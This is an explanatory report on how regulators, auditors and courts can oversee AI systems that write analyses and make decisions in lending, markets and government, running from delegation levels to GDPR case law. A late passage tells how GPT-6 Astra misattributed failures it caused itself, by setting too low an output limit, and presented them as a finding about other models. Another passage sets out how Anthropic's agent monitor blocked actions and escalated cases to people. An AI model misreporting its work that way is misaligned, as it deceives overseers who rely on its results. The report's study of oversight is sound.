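# Overseeing AI systems that produce analyses and decisions for markets and public institutions

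## How AI moved from influencing choices to making them

Oversight of an AI system is the ability to know what it does, correct it, stop it and hold someone answerable for it. Regulators, company boards, auditors, courts and legislators share this work. For several decades, the software used in banks, exchanges, newspapers and government offices mostly influenced people's choices, for example by ranking one product above another or marking a borrower as risky. Many of these institutions now use AI to write the analysis behind a decision, make the decision or carry it out. As they do, fewer people work through the reasons for any given outcome.

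Large language models (LLMs) and AI agents account for most of the change. An LLM is an AI system, trained on text, that writes, summarises and reasons in language. Its training consists largely of predicting the next word and produces a network of hundreds of billions of numbers. Hadfield and Koh (2025) stress in *An Economy of AI Agents* that the network's goals and behaviour are opaque. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes a series of actions, such as orders or payments, towards a goal. Most agents today consist of an LLM in a loop. The model writes out a next step, ordinary software executes it (a database query, an email, a transfer), and the result goes back to the model as the basis for the step after. The developer builds the AI system, and the deployer uses it on real cases. A bank that rents an LLM to read loan files is a deployer, and it usually knows far less than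 the developer about the model's training but far more about the borrowers.

Delegation means giving a person or system a task and the authority to settle it, but writers on AI define it differently. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines it as a transfer of authority to execute a task on the user's behalf. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, add that delegation also assigns responsibility for the outcome, so splitting up a task is not enough. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, define it by behaviour. In their account, a person delegates by adopting an AI output into a consequential decision with little checking, comparison or thought. The first two definitions require someone to grant authority, which an auditor can ask to see recorded, while under the third an organisation can delegate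 without anyone deciding to. Most studies so far measure willingness or self-reported use, as Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno concede, so nobody knows how common this unplanned delegation is.

### One loan, five arrangements

Suppose a bakery asks a bank for €50,000 to replace its ovens. The bank can use AI in five ways, each handing over more of the decision than the last.

In the lightest form of AI involvement, a system ranks or recommends. At a bank, for example, it sorts the day's loan applications so that officers open the promising ones first, or it suggests which loan to offer. When a bakery applies, an officer still reads its accounts and decides. She knows her reasons, she or her manager can change the result, and the bank is responsible for it. But perhaps nobody at the branch knows why the bakery's file sat near the bottom of the queue for nine days.

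With scoring, a statistical model fitted to thousands of past loans gives the bakery points for features such as years in business, existing debt and missed payments. The total corresponds to a probability of default, *p*. Suppose the bank earns €4,000 if the bakery repays and loses €28,000 if it defaults. Lending pays when (1 − *p*) × 4,000 is greater than *p* × 28,000, which means when *p* is below 4,000/32,000, or 12.5%. The bank sets its cut-off there and refuses a bakery that scores 14%. The analysts know why the features count as they do, and the managers know why they chose that cut-off, but the officer sees only the score. She can usually override it if she explains why, and the bank still answers for the result. Korinek (2026), in *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making*, classes credit scoring as advice that a person approves. That is formally correct, but where officers hardly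 ever depart from the cut-off, the score is a de facto decision, because in practice it settles the outcome.

The next step is an LLM that writes the analysis. It reads the bakery's tax returns, bank statements and lease, then drafts a credit memorandum that ends with a recommendation. The Dutch bank ING has something close to this for mortgages. According to Computer Weekly's *ING increases use of AI in mortgage application process*, its agent gathers and checks documents and explains possible outcomes, and an employee makes the final decision. The memorandum gives many reasons, but an officer who has not opened the tax returns cannot tell whether the draft misread the bakery's slow winters or left them out. She can rewrite it, but to do that well she would have to repeat the work the bank bought the system to avoid. By signing the memorandum, she becomes accountable for it within the bank,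 which remains accountable to everyone else.

At the next stage, the system decides, but a person must approve each output before it takes effect, an arrangement called a human in the loop. The refusal appears on the officer's screen with a button to confirm it. She can formally change anything, but according to Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, whether she can in practice depends on her having the time, information, incentives and engagement to contest the output. An officer with two hundred cases in an eight-hour day has under two and a half minutes for each, and she is held responsible for refusals whose reasons she has had no chance to learn.

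The last stage is an agent that acts. It writes to the bakery for the missing page of the lease, checks the company register, approves the loan within a limit, sends the contract and pays out. Bankers at a 2026 round table in Ukraine said that agents already sell loans and that the first deals have closed without a person, izvestia.kiev.ua reported in *ШІ-агенти*. The same bankers wanted people to keep final control because of the risk of errors. No person knows the agent's reasons when it decides, although someone may be able to reconstruct part of them from its log. Changing the result means undoing an action already taken. Tomašev and colleagues ask for stricter controls on tasks with irreversible effects, such as a financial trade, than on reversible ones, such as drafting an email. The bakery's loan falls somewhere between, because the bank can demand its money back but the bakery has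 already bought the ovens. The bank is responsible as the deployer, though it may have a claim against the developer.

Engineers have long graded automation by level. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The approver has less control than a human in the loop, because the agent asks for approval only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or meets a condition the user set beforehand. The observer can only read activity logs and use an emergency off switch. A supplier who promises "human approval" could mean sign-off on every case or only on those the agent refers to a person, so an overseer has to ask which. According to *Defining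 AI Agents* (2026), most agents are not yet fully autonomous.

### From trading rules to agents

Financial markets were the first to automate decisions. In the 1980s large US investors used a strategy called portfolio insurance, in which a program directed them to sell stock-index futures as prices fell. The presidential inquiry into the October 1987 crash found that this selling had deepened it. People had written the program's rules and could read them afterwards. Lenders then adopted statistical scores. The US company Fair Isaac introduced its general-purpose credit score in 1989, and in 1995 the mortgage financiers Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac encouraged lenders to use such scores. For these scores, people choose the features and calculate their weights from past data. Later machine-learning models also derived the combinations of features from data, which often made predictions more accurate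 but harder to explain.

Generated text reached ordinary offices after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Before then, software supplied numbers and people wrote the argument around them. Agents followed in October 2024, when Anthropic released a version of its Claude model that could operate a computer by looking at the screen and moving the cursor. Hadfield and Koh note that OpenAI released Codex, an agent for long software tasks, in May 2025. OpenAI divides AI development into five stages. The third is agents that work for several days on a user's behalf, and the fifth is systems that can run as whole organisations. By October 2026, Deutsche Bank was preparing to have its agents deal directly with its clients' agents, its technology chief told Reuters in CNA's *AI cuts some Deutsche Bank corporate loan decisions to minutes*.

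### Why organisations hand over more

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) observes that people and organisations have always delegated when they lacked a skill or when it was more efficient. The potential savings in lending are large. First Internet Bank, a US lender, cut the compliance review of a small-business loan from 8–10 hours to less than one, according to PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026). Deutsche Bank has cut its processing time for some smaller companies from weeks to minutes. Infobae's *La inteligencia artificial autónoma acelera la aprobación de créditos en los bancos* (2026) reports that the consultancy McKinsey puts the productivity gain in credit assessment at 40 to 80%, with routine cases almost fully automated and people handling the complicated ones. These figures come from banks describing their own projects and from a firm that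 sells advice on such projects. They measure time and output, not the quality of the loans, which takes years of repayments to assess.

Institutions also let AI systems make decisions because there are too many for people to handle. A fraud system that screens every card payment has to act before the payment clears, and no bank could hire enough people to look at each one. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) illustrates a deeper reason with driverless taxis. A passenger who had to specify every turn would gain nothing from the car. An agent is useful because it works out the steps itself, so nobody has approved them in advance. A deployer can limit the resulting loss of control but cannot remove it without giving up most of the benefit.

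Competition also pushes banks to automate lending. If one bank answers in ten minutes and another in three weeks, borrowers with good alternatives will take the quick offer, and the slow bank will be left with more of the applicants other banks turned down. So a bank that doubts automated lending may still find it costly to hold back. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) examines the same reasoning in warfare, where each side hands decisions to AI because the other might be doing so, and warns that the companies selling the tools may have exaggerated the threat. That warning applies only partly to banking, since a bank can see its rivals' loan offers. Banks do sometimes refuse to let AI act, however. CNA reports that major US banks have begun to block outside AI agents from operating inside customers' accounts.

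### The four parts of oversight

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), human control works only if people have enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond, and a workable way to stop the activity. Public institutions also need to be answerable for their decisions, because a person harmed by one still wants a remedy after the system is turned off. The work divides roughly as follows, though this varies by country and sector.

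| Part of oversight | Who does it inside the organisation | Who does it from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Know what the system does | Risk staff and internal auditors, using the developer's documentation | Regulators with powers of inspection, external auditors, journalists, researchers |
| Correct a result | Reviewing staff, complaints departments | Ombudsmen, tribunals, courts |
| Stop the system | Managers who control its access to accounts and orders; the board | Exchanges that can suspend a trading firm, regulators that can order a halt, legislators through bans |
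| Answer for the outcome | The board and the executives responsible | Courts, regulators and legislatures, which impose damages and fines or demand explanations |

No single body holds all four powers, and having one does not confer the others. An external auditor may understand the loan model better than anyone at the bank but have no power to switch it off. A court can correct the decision to refuse the bakery a loan without ever hearing of the nine hundred similar refusals. The power to stop a system also depends on being able to manage without it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no other acceptable way to run essential services.

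In 2020, after the pandemic had cancelled school exams, the UK government used an algorithm to assign grades. It marked down pupils from disadvantaged schools because of those schools' past results. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) reports that the algorithm was so opaque that officials could not defend its grades through the normal administrative or legal channels, and the government abandoned it. The government could do this within days because teachers had already submitted their own assessments, which grades could be based on instead.

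### A tool, or an actor in its own right

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues conclude from such cases that some AI systems form a fourth actor, the "Digital Gorilla", alongside people, the state and enterprises. Political thought usually treats those three as the actors that check one another's power, and technology as something they use. An AI system passes the paper's test for belonging to the fourth actor if others must arrange their behaviour around it, must treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and cannot easily bypass or override it. On this view, a bank that freezes an account because a fraud system flagged it is responding to another actor's decision. The claim is only about how the systems function, not whether they are conscious or are persons. Courts came to treat companies as actors for equally practical reasons, without supposing that a company has a mind. Markets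 fail the test because they have no clear boundary and nobody can attribute a particular output to them. At Davos in January 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari put it more bluntly, contrasting an ordinary knife, which is a tool, with AI, which he called a knife that can decide for itself what to cut (Andreiana, 2026, *Yuval Noah Harari la Davos*).

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, think it is a mistake to treat these models as agents with intentions. On their account, a large model condenses what huge numbers of people have written, much as a price condenses what buyers and sellers know, and someone who asks it for a cover letter is indirectly dealing with thousands of earlier applicants. People have long talked about markets and states as if they had intentions, and they now talk about chatbots the same way. Henry Farrell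 and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, group AI with markets and bureaucracies as a way of reorganising relations among people. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor start from a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology* and argue that benefits and harms arise when somebody deploys a system, so firms and governments have many chances to shape what happens.

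Part of this dispute is now dated, because Farrell and colleagues were writing in March 2025 about models that generate text and images, and they set aside "more agentive systems". Their description fits less well when an LLM corresponds with a borrower and pays out money. Chai and Railton allow finer distinctions by listing seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees, including representing its surroundings, pursuing goals, planning, learning and working without outside control. An AI loan agent ranks fairly high on planning, but its goals still come from the bank.

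The gorilla test is useful to an overseer mainly because its result depends on whose position one takes. A bank that has kept staff able to assess loans can replace its agent, so for that bank the agent is a tool. The bakery cannot bypass the agent, and it may get the same answer from every other bank in town if they rent the same model. If this situation is repeated across many institutions, it is one route to gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces them in its institutions. On answerability, though, the tool view is stronger, because a company that counts as an actor in law has assets a court can seize and directors it can summon, and an AI system has neither. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues do not ask for legal personhood, but a bank that used their vocabulary in its defence would be directing the bakery's claim at an AI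 system that cannot pay.

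## Finding where AI output settles the outcome

Before overseers can correct or stop an AI system, they have to know that it exists and how much it decides. The bank in the loan example can truthfully tell a regulator that an officer approves every loan decision, whether she studies each file or confirms two hundred refusals a day. Overseers try to find out how much of the work AI does from lists that organisations compile, the wording of published text and internal work records. These sources show where people use AI, but they seldom show whether its output settles the outcome, so overseers need an experiment to find that out.

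### Registers and surveys

The US government keeps one of the largest public registers of AI. A 2020 executive order required federal agencies to publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, with exemptions for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. In December 2024, 37 agencies listed more than 1,700 uses and classified 227 as affecting people's rights or safety. The accuracy of an inventory depends on how well the agency knows its own AI uses. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined 20 earlier inventories in 2023 and found incomplete or inaccurate entries in 15.

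Since April 2025, agencies have had to mark an AI use as "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects. This test comes close to the definition of a de facto decision, but each agency judges for itself whether a use meets it. An agency that regards its benefits score as one input among several will not mark it, even if caseworkers follow the score every time. If a caseworker pastes a claimant's file into a chatbot on her own initiative, that use will probably not appear in the inventory.

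Most of the evidence in finance comes from surveys. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, puts the share of firms adopting AI agents at 52%, including 29% that were still running pilots and 23% that had gone further. The centre surveyed 352 firms between October 2025 and January 2026. It warns that firms interested in AI were probably more likely to take part, that the sample contains relatively many small firms, and that nobody verified the answers.

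In an October 2026 survey, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, asked in more detail what the agents may do. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the results. Firms could report more than one kind of agent.

| What the firm's agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
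| Carry out actions within preset rules | 46% |
| Act alone, except that certain actions need a person's approval | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement | 2% |

Of the 105 UK finance firms that completed the full questionnaire, no more than 9% expected to use agents within a year to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. Agents in UK finance therefore have little formal authority over customers, though Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the figures do not describe the whole sector.

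The share of firms is also a poor guide to the share of decisions. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) notes that ten respondents accounted for 43% of reported AI systems and 62% of those that firms rated as highly material. If one of those ten belongs to the 2%, its agents may settle more cases than the systems of dozens of smaller firms. The previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), counted uses of AI instead of firms and found some automated decision-making in 55% of them and full autonomy in 2%. The two 2% figures cannot show a trend, because the earlier one is a share of uses and the later one is a share of firms.

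The first row of the table presents the larger difficulty. "Decision support" is the firm's own description, and it applies whether an officer weighs the AI's advice or always follows it. Firms may not know enough to describe some systems properly. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, but only 24% did for systems from outside suppliers. Those suppliers provide more than half of the highly material systems.

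### Estimating how much text AI wrote

Researchers can measure AI use in published text without asking the people who wrote it. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated the AI-written share of a whole body of text without labelling any single document. Their method needs two reference collections: texts that people wrote before ChatGPT came out, and texts of the same kind that an LLM produced. The researchers count how often each word occurs in each collection. LLMs favour some words much more than people do, so a batch that mixes both kinds of writing has word frequencies somewhere in between. If α is the AI-written share, the probability of finding a given sentence in the batch is

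(1 − α) × P(sentence) + α × Q(sentence)

where P is the sentence's probability under the human word frequencies and Q its probability under the AI ones. The researchers then pick the value of α that makes the whole batch most probable.

An example with one word shows how this works. Suppose "pivotal" occurs in 1% of human sentences, 9% of AI sentences, and 2.6% of the sentences in this year's press releases. The AI share of those press release sentences is then (2.6 − 1)/(9 − 1), or 20%. An estimate from one word would be very unreliable, because a fashion among human writers could change the word's frequency just as easily, so the actual method combines evidence from many words.

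The researchers applied the method to texts from January 2022 to September 2024, including 687,241 consumer complaints about US financial companies. They estimated that by the end of that period LLMs accounted for about 18% of the complaint text, 24% of the text on one press-release service, and 14% of the text in United Nations press releases. For complaints from before ChatGPT, when the true share was close to zero, the method gave an estimate of 1.5%, which gives an idea of its error.

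Growth slowed in late 2023. Liang and colleagues suggest that most people willing to use an LLM may already have been using one, or that newer models write more like people, so the method misses their text. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Models have improved greatly since September 2024, so the figures are more useful as a record of the first two years than as an estimate for today.

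They also concern writing rather than decisions. A customer may work out her whole complaint herself and ask an LLM only to tidy the English. A credit score or a payment order contains no prose, so AI could settle thousands of cases without leaving any text to analyse.

In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) checked 186,507 articles that 1,528 US newspapers published online between June and September 2025. They used Pangram, a commercial detector that labels a text as human-written, AI-generated or mixed. Pangram flagged 9.1% of the articles, 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed. The rate was 1.7% at newspapers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. It was 31% for articles in languages other than English, most of which were in Spanish.

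Readers would rarely have known that AI was used. Of 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, seven disclosed it, and 186 of the newspapers had no public policy on AI use. The researchers also checked the facts in 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim, such as an invented quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41 of the articles labelled AI-generated and 5 of those labelled human-written. Some of that gap may come from thin editing, because small papers use more AI and probably have fewer editors. Even so, the invented quotations suggest to an overseer that nobody checked the AI's text before it was published. An overseer can learn much less from a "mixed" label, because the reporter may have written the article and had an LLM polish it, or the LLM may have written it and the reporter polished it.

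### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

A detector misses some AI texts and flags some human ones, so the share it flags differs from the true share. Let *s* be the proportion of AI texts that the detector catches, *f* the proportion of human texts that it wrongly flags, and π the true share of AI texts. Then

flagged share = *s* × π + *f* × (1 − π)

and therefore

π = (flagged share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

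Suppose the detector flags 9% of articles and catches 95% of AI texts. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the true share of AI texts is (0.09 − 0.01)/(0.95 − 0.01), or 8.5%. With a rate of 5%, it is (0.09 − 0.05)/(0.95 − 0.05), or 4.4%. So raising the assumed false-alarm rate by four percentage points cuts the estimate almost in half.

| False-alarm rate | True share of AI articles | Flagged articles that people in fact wrote |
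|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.4% | 1% |
| 1% | 8.5% | 10% |
| 5% | 4.4% | 53% |

The last column matters to anyone who wants to act on a single case. Out of 1,000 articles, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would correctly flag 42 and wrongly flag 48. An editor who disciplined reporters because of these flags would be wrong more than half the time.

The newspaper estimate therefore depends heavily on Pangram's false-alarm rate, and staff of the company that makes Pangram co-wrote the paper. The paper includes a check that outsiders can follow. Russell and colleagues ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used an LLM to write one, and it flagged five. That is a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which puts the newspaper figure in the first row of the table. But these articles came from three national newspapers, and the rate could be higher for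 the formulaic weather and sports reports in local newspapers.

The share of AI texts that the detector catches is harder to measure, because nobody has a collection of newspaper articles known for certain to be AI-written. In a test on 1,000 articles, GPTZero, a rival detector, gave the same label to 98.4% of the articles Pangram labeled human but only 78.4% of those Pangram labeled AI. The researchers attribute much of that disagreement to how the two products treat mixed texts. If Pangram caught only 80% of AI articles, the true share would be about 11%. The 9% figure could therefore be somewhat too low, but it would be much too high only if the false-alarm rate were far higher than the researchers measured.

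### Work records

Inside an organisation, logs and messages can show who did what. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's own research its Claude models do. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic used internal records, including Slack messages, to rate the work on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). The scale comes from Epoch AI, a research group that has also listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated how far current systems automate each. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

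Anthropic rated 26% of its research and development work at level 4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none had reached level 5. Its own models did the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. If the models tend to give AI too much credit, 26% is too high. People could check this by rating a random sample of the same records. The percentage also depends on how one weights the tasks, because a decision about what to train next counts for more than a hundred routine tests.

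Even where AI "leads" in this sense, a supervisor could reject the result, so AI does not necessarily settle the outcome. The company's monitoring figures are more informative about individual steps. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August and that Anthropic analysed more than a billion of their decisions. An automatic monitor checked each action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reviewed the activity afterwards and passed about 50 high-priority cases a week to people. Supervisors also see finished work, but they can have looked at very few of those billion decisions before they took effect.

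Outsiders cannot repeat such a measurement without access to the records, and even with access they may not be able to publish what they find. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluator METR examined internal evidence on a related question, how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR described the missing evidence in general terms, and it had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions. A regulator with inspection powers would not have to negotiate for that right.

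Reviewers can examine a bank's records in the same way. The loan system usually records how long the loan officer had a file open, whether she looked at the tax returns and how much of the draft memorandum she changed. If she had the file open for eight seconds and opened no documents, there is good reason to suspect that she accepted the draft without checking it. Longer times are harder to interpret, because she may have been reading carefully or may have left the file open while doing something else.

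### A randomised test of influence

Many organisations track the override rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers change or reject. A low rate may mean that reviewers are following the AI without thinking, or that they are reaching the same answers independently. To tell which, an overseer has to know what the reviewers would have decided without the AI.

A randomised test supplies that comparison. The AI assesses every loan file as usual, but the bank shows its recommendation only to half of the officers, chosen by lot. The others decide from the same documents, with the same time limits, and never see it. The overseer then compares how often each half reaches the AI's answer. Here are invented results for two banks:

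| | Agreement with the AI, output hidden | Agreement with the AI, output shown | Difference | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 70% | 96% | 26 points | 4% |
| Bank B | 95% | 96% | 1 point | 4% |

Both banks have the same override rate. At Bank B, the officers would have reached nearly all of these answers without the AI, so it saves time but changes few results. At Bank A, they would have disagreed with the AI on 30% of files, but seeing its recommendation led them to accept its answer on 26% of all files, or 87% of the potential disagreements. This assumes that no officer rejects an answer because the AI gave it. Bank A's AI therefore in effect decides most of the cases where the officers would have disagreed with it.

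With 200 files in each half, the margin of error on Bank A's 26 points is about seven points either way. The true margin is wider, because one strict officer can affect dozens of files. A branch with only six officers should randomise by file instead, so that each officer decides some files with the recommendation and some without. But officers may then apply what they have learned from the AI to files where they cannot see its recommendation, which makes the AI's influence look smaller than it is.

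Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran this kind of test on real bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge received risk scores for only a random selection of defendants. They reported in 2023 that providing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions, though the court's use of a scoring system might have suggested otherwise.

The test can still understate the AI's role. Officers who have worked with a system for five years may have absorbed its cut-offs and so agree with it even when its output is hidden. It is better to run the test before everyone has the system, or to include staff who have never used it. If the AI also decides which files the officers open first, that affects both halves of the test alike, so the overseer has to randomise the order as well. Officers who know about the test may read more carefully than usual. A fraud system that blocks payments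 within a fraction of a second doesn't need this test, because it clearly decides the outcome without anyone reviewing its output first.

A large influence is not necessarily harmful. If the AI predicts defaults better than the officers do, Bank A may be making better loans. But a difference in agreement rates doesn't show whether its officers would notice when the AI is wrong.

### When a score counts as a decision in law

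European law has also had to address when automated output settles a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Companies could seemingly avoid this rule by having one firm calculate a score and another make the decision.

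In a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether calculating a credit score can count as making a decision. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. When she asked how the bureau had calculated it, SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret for business reasons. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. In December 2023 the Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Court reasoned that the law would otherwise have a gap, because the borrower could demand an explanation only from the lender, which did not have one.

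Whether a lender "draws strongly" on a score is a question of fact, much like "principal basis" in the US inventories, and the Court set no percentage for it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. That evidence has the same weakness as an override rate, because a lender that would have refused the same people after reading their bank statements would produce the same pattern. Hiding the score from a random half of the loan officers would show how strongly the lender relies on it. A result like Bank A's would support a claim that the score is the decision, and one like Bank B's would count against it.

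The ruling's reach is less clear when a bank calculates its own score and an officer signs the refusal. The bank holds the weights, so the gap that worried the Court hardly arises, and the question becomes whether the officer's involvement is meaningful. European data protection authorities say in their guidance that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The same issue arises when an LLM writes a memorandum that ends in a recommendation, and it is harder to resolve because the officer can point to pages of reasons she did not write. The bakery may not be able to use Article 22 at all, because the GDPR protects natural persons. The baker could invoke it if she had applied in her own name, but a limited company could not.

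## Checking AI-written analysis before relying on it

Once overseers know that AI output settles an outcome, they need to check whether the output is right. Written analysis is especially hard to check. A fund manager who buys shares based on a research report, or a minister who follows a consultant's advice, has usually not seen the evidence behind it. An LLM writes equally fluently whether or not that evidence supports its conclusion.

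### Investment research

An equity research report is an analyst's assessment of a listed company, usually with a forecast of its earnings. In December 2023 FactSet, which sells financial data to analysts, added a generative AI tool called Mercury to its platform at no extra charge. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) used the launch as a natural experiment. The data cover reports by US analysts from January 2022 to October 2024, with 46,853 pairs of a report and a company it covers. The researchers compared how reports citing FactSet changed after the launch with how other reports changed over the same period. They adjusted for the analyst, the date, and the circumstances of each company and broker in a given year.

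After the launch, the FactSet reports drew on 26% more sources, covered 24% more topics and used 21% more analytical methods. Analysts also published them sooner after earnings announcements. But their earnings forecasts became 0.157 standard deviations less accurate relative to other analysts' forecasts for the same company. The extra trading that normally accompanies a report was also lower by 21% of the sample average.

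Accuracy fell mainly among analysts who followed many companies, worked in small teams or revised several companies' forecasts on the same day. Xue and colleagues conclude that the tool gave busy analysts more material than they had time to weigh. To test this, they trained a random forest, a standard machine-learning model, to predict earnings from the signals in each report, the company's accounts and other analysts' recent forecasts. The model's accuracy did not fall after the launch, which suggests that the information was as good as before. But this is weak evidence, because the model could do well from the accounts and the other forecasts while hardly using the report. The conclusion gets more support from a separate finding that the positive and negative signals in the reports predicted later earnings as well as they had before the launch. However, the researchers could see only which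 reports cited FactSet, not which analysts used Mercury.

In *Beyond Automation*, Shanthikumar and Yoo found that investment banks' spending on AI was associated with timelier, better and bolder forecasts. In their account, analysts used the time they saved to gather private information and take part in more earnings calls. An AI tool probably helps analysts when it saves them time, but may not when it gives them many more items to reconcile before a deadline. Someone overseeing a research department therefore learns more from how many companies each analyst covers than from how many sources the reports cite.

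Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Content Problem* summarises a study by Mark Bradshaw and colleagues of how markets responded to about 76,000 articles on Seeking Alpha, a website where investors publish their own analyses. The share of articles that detectors classed as AI-assisted rose from 1.6% to a peak of 13.5% after ChatGPT came out, then dropped once the site enforced a ban in 2023. From the ten minutes before publication to the ten minutes after, trading volume rose by 15.6% for human articles and 8.0% for AI-assisted ones. AI-assisted articles by people with at least 18 months on the site got a stronger response than those by newcomers.

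AI also let contributors write about companies that nobody had covered. At the peak of AI use, the share of firms with coverage rose from about 40% to 47%, and market liquidity improved by 5 to 6%. So a mediocre article may be better than none. Trading volume is a poor measure of accuracy, because a persuasive false article could produce a lot of trading.

The publication of a text occasionally coincides with a much larger market move. On 22 February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini Research published a memo, written as if in June 2028, in which AI replaces office workers, consumer spending falls and a financial crisis follows. Citrini presented the memo, which was written by humans, as a scenario, not a prediction. The next day the Dow Jones share index fell about 1.7%, and some companies named in the memo, such as American Express and DoorDash, fell much further. But President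 Trump had announced new tariffs that weekend, and investors had been selling software shares for weeks out of fear of AI. Anthropic also published a post that Monday about using Claude to modernise old business software, and IBM's shares lost 13%. Whatever started the fall, trading programs that react in the same way may have enlarged it. Comparing the companies in the memo with similar ones it left out would measure its effect better than the index does, though fear about a lender in the memo can easily spread to one outside it.

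### Reports that AI agents write alone

The FactSet analysts still wrote their own forecasts. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026), a study by JPMorgan researchers, tested AI agents working without an analyst. The researchers collected 100 professional reports by two firms on 25 large US companies, then had four "deep research" agents, which search the web and write long reports, produce equivalents in the same format. The table gives the results for the first firm's format, with the best and worst agent on each measure.

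| Measure | Best agent | Worst agent | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality score, from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent) | 2.31 | 2.02 | 2.84 |
| Average error in revenue forecasts | 18.7% | 24.7% | 10.6% |
| Average error across six financial items | 17.5% | 27.6% | 17.1% |
| Claims that the cited source supports | 86% | 53% | few citations |

The error is the gap between forecast and result, divided by the average of the two. A forecast of 110 against a result of 90 has an error of 20%. The professionals' overall lead is tiny because they did very badly on one item, free cash flow, with an error of 52%. Against the second firm, the best agent was ahead on revenue and the professionals were well ahead on earnings per share. Results for target share prices were mixed.

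The design gave the agents one advantage, because Haque and colleagues generated the AI reports after the professional ones had come out, and in some cases after the company had announced its results. They told the agents to use only earlier sources, and almost all the cited sources were earlier, but an agent may still have picked up later information that it did not cite.

The agents ran on models from 2025, and newer ones are considerably better. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), in a test on real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. The repetition matters because a person who asks only once cannot tell whether a correct answer was luck.

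In its October 2026 round of tests, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own research work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The top two models met 65% of the criteria Epoch applies to its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that 65% is still a failure, since Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces if an employee had submitted it. The November round included newer models, but Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that again none of the six met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

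In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Most fact-checkers would have missed the mistake because the 22% figure matched the experiment's records. Only someone who looked at how the experiment was set up could have found that the explanation was wrong.

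### A consultant's report and a plan for regulations

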